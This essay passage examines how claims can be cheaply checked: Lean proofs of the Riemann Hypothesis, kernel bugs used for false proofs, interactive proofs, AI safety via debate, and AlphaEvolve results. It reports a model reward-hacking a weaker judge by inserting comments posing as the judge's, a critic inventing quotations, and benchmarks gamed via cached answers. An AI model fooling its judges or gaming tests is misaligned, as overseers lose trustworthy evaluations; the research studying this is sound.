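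Few other statements are this easy to inspect. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, rested on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem false, but not against one that makes it easier to prove.

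Careless definitions can also invalidate a claim. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a full Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis and said it contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line labelled in a comment as a stub of the zeta function.

Even when the theorem is right, the formal proof may not be the one in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a false argument for a true statement, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where p(0) = 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

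They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since resolving ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem. That result is about the worst case, and an expert can still check a line as short as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis by reading it.

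### Axioms and bugs

Anyone can prove the Riemann Hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Sutherland's log shows that the Riemann Hypothesis and the four other main theorems in the release depend only on the three standard ones. An extra axiom can have a legitimate purpose, such as standing in for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

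The checker could also be wrong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always end up at 1.

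de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how the false proof got through. When a definition had a parameter that it never used, the kernel could lose track of the parameter without checking it. Kumar's file exploited this to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That checker did examine the neglected spot, but an unrelated bug made it miss a wrong name inside the expression there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug.

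De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but less so about a prover who looks for flaws in both checkers and builds a proof to exploit them. Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

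Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. He first asked Claude, on 30 July, for a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, relies on a single proof about the whole program. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems, set theory contains a model in which they all hold, so they can't contradict one another.

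This proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so there is some circularity. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, and proved that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way.

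Some bugs in Lean are unrelated to its logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text, which let it display a bogus proof of the theorem as though it had passed. The fault affected stable versions up to and including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann files, so it matters that he and others also ran separate checkers on an export of the proof. The export is plain data, so code hidden in the original files can't interfere with the check.

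### What people had paid for already

Checking took minutes because other people had spent years building Mathlib. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors. Without it, Alpöge would have had to define the zeta function himself, and reviewers would have had to check his definition. The next person to work on the zeta function can also use the existing definition.

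Writing the proof in Lean used to take the most work. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took around 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers spending a few hours at weekends filling in pieces of the proof of the prime number theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that Buzzard had a five-year project to formalize the same theorem and laughed in April at the idea that AI would help.

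The usual measure of this work is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary written proof. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is roughly 2,100 lines per page, or a factor of about 50 if a page holds 40 lines.

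The de Bruijn factor depends heavily on how tidy the code is. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that people pruned from 500,000 lines to 200,000. The Riemann proof has no factor yet because there is no finished written version to compare it with. Alpöge had spoken of a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke. He also said that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might be unnecessary.

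Long proofs can take a lot of computing power to check, even automatically. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura says the current way of running independent checkers won't scale to the billion-line libraries people are now proposing. Formalising mathematics too quickly can also make the result less valuable. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort, but warn that rushing to formalise everything would more likely do lasting damage.

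### Knowing that it is true

Mathematicians can be confident that the Riemann Hypothesis is true before they understand why, as with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Alpöge is partly in this position. According to Hindustan Times, he admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He refers anyone in doubt to the Lean code.

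The code can remove doubts about the theorem, but it doesn't show which of its 17 million lines contain the new idea. People need to know that to adapt the method to another problem or see which assumptions it doesn't need. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation within days. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

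### Which claims about AI could have a formal proof?

A machine-checked proof can show that an algorithm always returns the right answer. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, notes that Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in production software. An AI developer could likewise verify a faster way of multiplying matrices inside a model. De Moura recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only for critical code. AI-written proofs may change that. The theorem still has to be stated carefully, because a theorem about exact numbers doesn't cover a chip that rounds them.

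Bounds under stated assumptions are also suitable. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters x in the direction that reduces its error f(x) fastest. Suppose that f is convex (bowl-shaped, roughly speaking), has its minimum at x*, and has a slope that changes at a rate of at most L. Then k steps of size 1/L from a starting point x₀ lead to a point x_k with

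f(x_k) − f(x*) ≤ L‖x₀ − x*‖² / (2k).

With L = 10, a starting distance of 2 and 100 steps, the error is within 10 × 4 / 200 = 0.2 of the minimum. Lean can check a proof that this holds for every convex function that meets the theorem's conditions. But the error of a large neural network isn't a convex function of its parameters, so we can't use the theorem to predict how well the training will go.

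Formalising results about algorithms can be laborious too. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity, who had formalised parts of complexity theory years earlier, recalled that the advice afterwards was to avoid it because it was too painful. AI now does much of that work, but people still have to decide what the theorem should say.

Nobody knows how to state most claims about whether an AI system is safe as theorems. For example, "this model is honest" could mean that the model's answer to every question matches what it believes, but there is no agreed formal definition of what a model believes. We could instead require every answer to be true, but then a model that makes a sincere mistake would count as dishonest. We could also define belief as the result of a particular measurement of the model's internal activity, but then the theorem would be about that measurement. Lean could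 check a proof of any of these versions once it was formally defined, but people would still disagree about whether that version meant honesty. The Riemann Hypothesis doesn't have this problem because mathematicians already agree on what it means.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the claim an author makes from the artefact that a tool checks. A proof assistant can reliably check the artefact, but a person has to judge whether it matches what the author meant. Asking several AI models doesn't settle this, they argue, because models that misread a claim in the same way will agree. They add that a tool can't check claims that it can't express, or claims about the world that need data. Even when a safety property has an exact definition, proving that a large trained network has it can be extremely hard.

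A formal proof can still settle part of a safety argument. Lean could almost instantly confirm the earlier calculation of how likely reviewers are to catch at least one of ten acts of sabotage. But only experiments can show how often reviewers catch a single act and whether their misses are independent.

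## Can a prover's arguments make a hard claim cheap to check?

Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof. A checker who accepts a small, known chance of error can often do far less work, because random questions expose most false answers. If a prover also has to reply to those questions, the checker can check some claims that nobody knows how to certify in writing.

### Checking at random

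The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised the random check of matrix products mentioned earlier, which compares A times (B times r) with C times r. The entries of the column r can be 0s and 1s chosen by coin flips. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one check takes three million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a billion. The check always accepts a correct C and accepts a wrong one at most half the time.

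A small example shows where the half comes from. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product has 51 instead of 50. The error stays hidden with the columns (0, 0) and (1, 0), which multiply the wrong entry by zero. The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 51 and 94 where the true product gives 50 and 93. In larger matrices, several errors in a row can cancel out, but once the other coin flips are fixed, at most one of the two possible flips for a given wrong entry makes them cancel.

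A wrong product passes all 20 independent checks with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million. The 20 checks take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the work of computing the product. The probability bound also holds against a cheat who knows the method, because the checker picks r after receiving C.

### Cross-examining a prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover who may be lying. The sum-check protocol is the standard example. Suppose the prover claims that the polynomial

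g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y

adds up to 11 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. This is true, since the four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after division by 101.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, s(x) = x² + 4x + 3, and claims that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5. Since s(5) = 48, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48.
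2. The prover sends t(y) = 28y + 10 and claims that it equals g(5, y). The verifier confirms that t(0) + t(1) = 10 + 38 = 48, then picks a random y, say 7. This gives t(7) = 206, or 4 modulo 101.
3. The verifier works out g(5, 7) without help. It is also 206, or 4, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover claims a total of 12, the true s(x) would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as x² + 5x + 3, which agrees with s(x) only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 53 instead of 48. The prover then has to defend a second false sum, and after that a false value of g(5, 7), which the verifier detects by computing g(5, 7) directly. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the prover escapes detection with a probability of at most 2/101 in the first round and 1/101 in the second, or about 3% in total. In general, with v variables, a degree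 of at most d in each and a prime p, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most vd/p.

A verifier can add four numbers without a protocol. With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the protocol lets the verifier check it in 100 short rounds with one evaluation of g. If g has degree at most 3 in each variable and p is larger than 2^100, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 10^-27.

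This is enough to check the universal claim in the safeguards example, where 100 features gave 2^100 kinds of input. We can turn any logical formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, replacing "u and v" with uv, and replacing "not u" with 1 − u. No input is unsafe exactly when the polynomial for "unsafe" adds up to zero over all inputs. So a prover can convince the verifier of any true claim of this kind, even one without a short certificate.

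Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a polynomial-time verifier can settle exactly these problems by questioning a prover. The theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power, and an honest prover may need an enormous amount. In the example, it has to add up 2^100 terms or find a shortcut.

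The method also needs a formula. The verifier evaluated g at (5, 7), although real inputs are only zeros and ones. People can judge whether a contract clause is sound, but they can't evaluate it at x = 5. Human judgement is a black box, meaning that it gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can consult a black box.

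### Adding an opponent

A second prover can take the place of the algebra in sum-check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, if Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where one side can't answer the other, rather than everything about the two places.

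They also show how to settle a huge count this way. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
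| 0 to 99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88 to 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 to 93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's counts add up at each split and that 91 is 7 × 13. For primes below 2^100, the game takes 100 splits and one test of whether a number is prime. If Alice's original count is right, she can answer every challenge truthfully and Bob cannot win.

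The theorem behind this uses the quantifiers from the safeguards example. Any PSPACE problem can be written in the form "there is some x₀ such that for every x₁ there is some x₂ …", ending in a formula that is quick to evaluate. Alice makes the "some" choices and Bob makes the "every" choices. If the statement is true, Alice always has a choice that keeps it true whatever Bob does. The judge evaluates the formula only once, at the end. So with perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, even when a step in the formula depends on a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for a question of length n, the judge only needs to look at a number of places in the transcript proportional to log n.

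These results measure only the judge's work. To pick the half with the wrong count, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues base the practical case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle. In their own modest first experiment, two AI agents argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing a few pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

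### Flaws that neither side can find

People can usually confirm a flaw once someone shows it to them, as Christiano points out, but that doesn't help if nobody can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this happened in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that had a fatal error somewhere, without either side knowing where.

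They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but was built to be very hard to factor. In a slightly simplified version, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and some large number X, and none between X and its square root. The honest debater can prove that the number isn't prime, so one of these two reasons must be false. But identifying the false one would reveal roughly where the smallest factor lies, and repeating the game would find the factor. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

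Here a judge could notice that factoring is harder than testing whether a number is prime, but the physics arguments contained no such clue. To build an argument like these, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true even though the main answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then supports the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument has many plausible steps, and the debater doesn't know which of them are false.

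Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong. A judge who checks steps at random needs to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the error. If 100 steps were wrong, checking 29 would give the same chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. If the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, debate reaches MA instead of PSPACE. MA is the class of claims that have a written proof which a polynomial-time checker can verify with a small chance of error.

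### Three ways round the problem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice, the prover, writes out her complete reasoning in steps that people could judge. Bob goes through all the steps, and a person judges only the one he disputes. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. An honest debater needs only polynomial computing power, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The researchers also used Lean to check their main theorem for judges whose answers vary at random.

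Their guarantee holds only if Alice can write out her reasoning. That works for a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but Bob can read every line. The requirement is harder to meet if a model reaches its answer by a short route that people couldn't follow, because a version they could follow might be too long for any machine to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into sub-claims but changes who has to find the error. Alice breaks up her claim, and Bob gives each sub-claim a probability. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice has hidden an error so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give all the sub-claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular one is unreasonable.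 An honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's therefore wins on average against false claims.

However, Bob can use the same tactic against some true claims. Suppose a correct argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to hold. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion's probability drops to 37%, and Alice would have to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims don't change the conclusion's probability much. If the conclusion needed only 900 of the 1,000 steps, Bob's doubts would barely affect it. Rejecting unstable arguments is safe, but it means the protocol also rejects some correct ones. Defining stability was also hard. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem because the definition used the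 wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

Debate also needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of them arguing for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate*. Other researchers had proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box, roughly because the verifier has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the result to stay the same when a small fraction ε of the black box's answers change. In one of their protocols, the verifier then checks a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of 10,000 human judgements, the verifier checks on the order of 100 of them. They suggest making results robust by asking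 several people the same question and taking the majority answer, though this doesn't help if people tend to make the same mistake.

### Debates with real judges

All of this describes the best possible debaters, which training may not produce. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the training goal. If the debater who responds to a proposal aims to minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because in the worst case nothing it says changes the verdict. Another possible goal is to minimise regret, which is roughly how much worse a debater does than it would have done with the best strategy. If both debaters do this, the number of wrong verdicts stays small.

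*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on debate between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without hidden information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method got worse as the stronger system improved.

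Elasky and colleagues tested judges that had access to all the information. A stronger AI model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In debate, a critic also argued for or against the solution. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that had produced it. The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Their scores were 14 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in three pairs of models, and hardly different in the other two. Where debate helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points.

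In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to just summarise its objections. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Letting the two sides reply to each other gave no measurable improvement over a single critique, so the gain came from having a good reviewer rather than from the long exchanges that the theory relies on.

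A judge that works well in a one-off test may fail once training rewards a model for whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, most often by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own or the critic's. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in nearly every answer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

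The gain depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. When the researchers also gave the judge no room to reason, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal by the first model partly offset this, so replies may matter more when the judge is weak. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. This is evidence against the assumption that the side with the truth has the easier task.

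Human judges have done somewhat better. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, across five set-ups. In the basic set-up, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also ran debates for AI judges.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
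| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser, arguing for a true or a false statement, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is more informative than the 16-point gain, because people who started at 41% would have reached 50% by guessing. About two verdicts in five were still wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65%. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so their results show little about questions they couldn't have answered alone.

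Debaters can also sway people without any new evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They used only rewrites that had shifted at least one of six AI judges, so unselected rewrites would probably have a smaller effect. But training debaters would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

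### Which research claims break into steps?

Debate works best when the debaters can narrow their dispute to something the judge can look up or recompute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an argument over a proposed change to a large program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The other side cites a software library's documentation, and the critic replies that the working system uses a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

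A record of a training run can be divided in the same way as the count of primes. If two parties disagree about the model that 100,000 training steps produced, they can compare their records at step 50,000 and keep halving the disputed stretch until they reach a single step, which takes at most 17 halvings. The judge then recomputes that step. Irving and colleagues note that this works only for a deterministic process, so the record has to include every random choice, and the judge's hardware has to round numbers the same way as the hardware used for training. The check would then show whether the developer followed the stated recipe, but not how the resulting model behaves.

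Experimental results are harder to check this way, because argument can't replace a measurement. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about how a coin landed in which nobody shows the judge the coin. If a paper reports 1,000 small tests and the judge can rerun any of them, a critic can name one with a wrong result for the judge to rerun. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a single rerun won't settle whether that result is wrong. And if the result comes from one training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, the judge can examine the logs and the analysis, but has to take someone's word that the logs are genuine.

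Claims that rest on broad judgement may have no steps for a judge to check. An expert can have good grounds for saying "this line of research is the most promising" without being able to fully explain why. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more cases than they can defend with an argument a layperson could verify step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience. The same may be true of an AI model that has learned from a great deal of data. A judge can check how often the model's past judgements were right, but this requires similar cases in which the answer is already known.

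## Which claims about making AI more capable are cheap to check?

Some claims about making AI more capable are easy to check, but others take as much computing to check as the original experiment did, or days of an expert's time. Capabilities research seems easier to judge than whether an idea is "promising" because its results are measurements, such as how fast a program runs or how many errors a model makes after being trained in a new way. Where those results are easy to check, AI systems could speed up the research with little human review.

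### One multiplication fewer

One of the easiest results to check is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for proposing and grading programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

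Strassen's method shows what a check involves. The top-right entry of a 2×2 product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen computes it as

(a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ + a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂).

Multiplying out the brackets gives a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ + a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂. The first and last terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. The method saves work because it reuses both products in other entries. The algebra holds whatever the letters stand for, so a few lines prove the claim for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

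Checking AlphaEvolve's method works the same way but involves more terms. Each of the 48 products has 16 coefficients for the entries of the first matrix, 16 for the second, and 16 for how much it adds to each entry of the result. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to pick one entry from each of the three matrices. For each combination, a computer adds up 48 terms and checks that the total is 1 if the product of the first two entries is part of the third, and 0 if not. This takes fewer than 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Novikov and colleagues rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so rounding errors in the check can't hide a mistake.

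Google published the method and a program that checks it. Within days, an outsider was trying to confirm the method independently in Lean. In *AlphaEvolve Matmul Verification*, Xu (2025) reported being stuck on the last step of that attempt.

Finding the method took far more work than checking it, but Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that Google hadn't published the computing used, the human time or the number of failed attempts. AlphaEvolve found the 48-product method indirectly, by repeatedly rewriting a program that searches for such methods. It ran each version from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. So evaluating a search program can take a lot of computing even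 when checking what it finds takes almost none.

### Correct, but new and useful?

The arithmetic confirms that the method is correct. Google also presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Checking that requires a literature search, because the claim covers everything published before. Novikov and colleagues themselves mention that some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those don't work when the entries are themselves matrices. They also mention a method that needs only 47, but it works only for arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1. A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, noted that somebody else had announced a similar result earlier.

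Usefulness is even harder to establish. The method uses complex numbers, so Davis, who stresses that he isn't an expert in the field, doubted that it had any practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the true count for matrices of ordinary numbers could be from 50 to 144. Dumas and colleagues removed this objection by transforming the method into one that uses only fractions and still needs 48 multiplications.

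Counting only multiplications also leaves out the additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. That total of 252 is more than the school method's 112 (64 multiplications and 48 additions) for a single pair of 4×4 matrices. The new method starts to save work when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks takes much longer than adding them. Based on the leading terms of the operation counts, 7.375n^2.7925 for the new method and 2n³ for the school method, the new method needs fewer operations for n×n matrices once n is above about 540. Finding out whether it runs faster requires a timed test.

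Davis raises a similar problem with AlphaEvolve's success rate. Google tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. But Google published problem statements only for the cases where AlphaEvolve beat the record, so outsiders can't check the 20% figure.

### A bound with seven million parameters

A numerical search can also produce a result that is easy to check even when the search uses approximate arithmetic. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on the exponent ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. This exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying n×n matrices grows as n becomes very large. OpenAI later published its proof that ω is 2.25. If that proof is right,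 the August bound is out of date but still true.

An earlier theorem had reduced the question to an optimisation problem. Any set of parameters that satisfies the problem's constraints gives a valid upper bound on ω, even if a better set exists. Dupont and colleagues searched over about seven million parameters, up from about 25,000 in the previous record. They used gradient descent, then had AlphaEvolve improve the search program. A checker can skip the search and test the final parameters against the constraints.

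Some quantities in the constraints have no exact formula, so Dupont and colleagues replace each one with an upper bound that has its own certificate. Overestimating these quantities can weaken the bound on ω but can't make it false. The checker still has to trust the theorem that connects the optimisation problem to matrix multiplication, but that is a single proof that people can study and later records can reuse.

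### Records that anyone can rerun

A training-speed record is a claim about how long a physical process takes, so checking it requires training the model again and timing the run. Anyone with the code and similar hardware can do this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, researchers compete to train a small language model quickly without losing quality. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the speedrun among tasks that a program can score, and note that the company Prime Intellect reported that its AI agents had beaten the human baseline it used.

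One rerun may not be enough, because training involves random choices. Suppose training times vary with a standard deviation of 1%, and agents try 1,000 settings that are all exactly as fast as the old record. The luckiest run will still look about 3% faster. Rerunning the winning setting removes this bias, because nobody picked the new run for being fast. If the setting really is 0.5% faster, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 32 runs each of the old and new settings, or 64 runs in total, compared with the 1,000 it took to find the result.

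The result of checking a claim about faster code depends on the test program, even though the checker only has to confirm that the new code gives the right answers and then time it. Suppose the test runs the old program first and leaves its answer in memory. A new program could return the stored answer without computing anything, and the test would record a correct answer and an enormous speed-up. A person who reads the test code could spot this and fix it by clearing the memory and using fresh inputs. But an automated search that runs thousands of programs against the same test may find the loophole first, because the search rewards high scores.

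Outsiders may also lack the means to run the test. According to Davis, Google reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1% and sped up two other parts of its computing by 32% and 15%. Davis found these results impressive but couldn't evaluate them because Google had given too little information. Google's engineers can time the old and new code on their own machines, while outsiders have to rely on what Google reports.

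### How fast is the old method?

Comparisons between training methods are much harder to check. Gradient descent is a basic optimiser, or rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW, which changes each parameter w by the rule

w_{t+1} = w_t − η m_t / (√v_t + ε) − ηλw_t.

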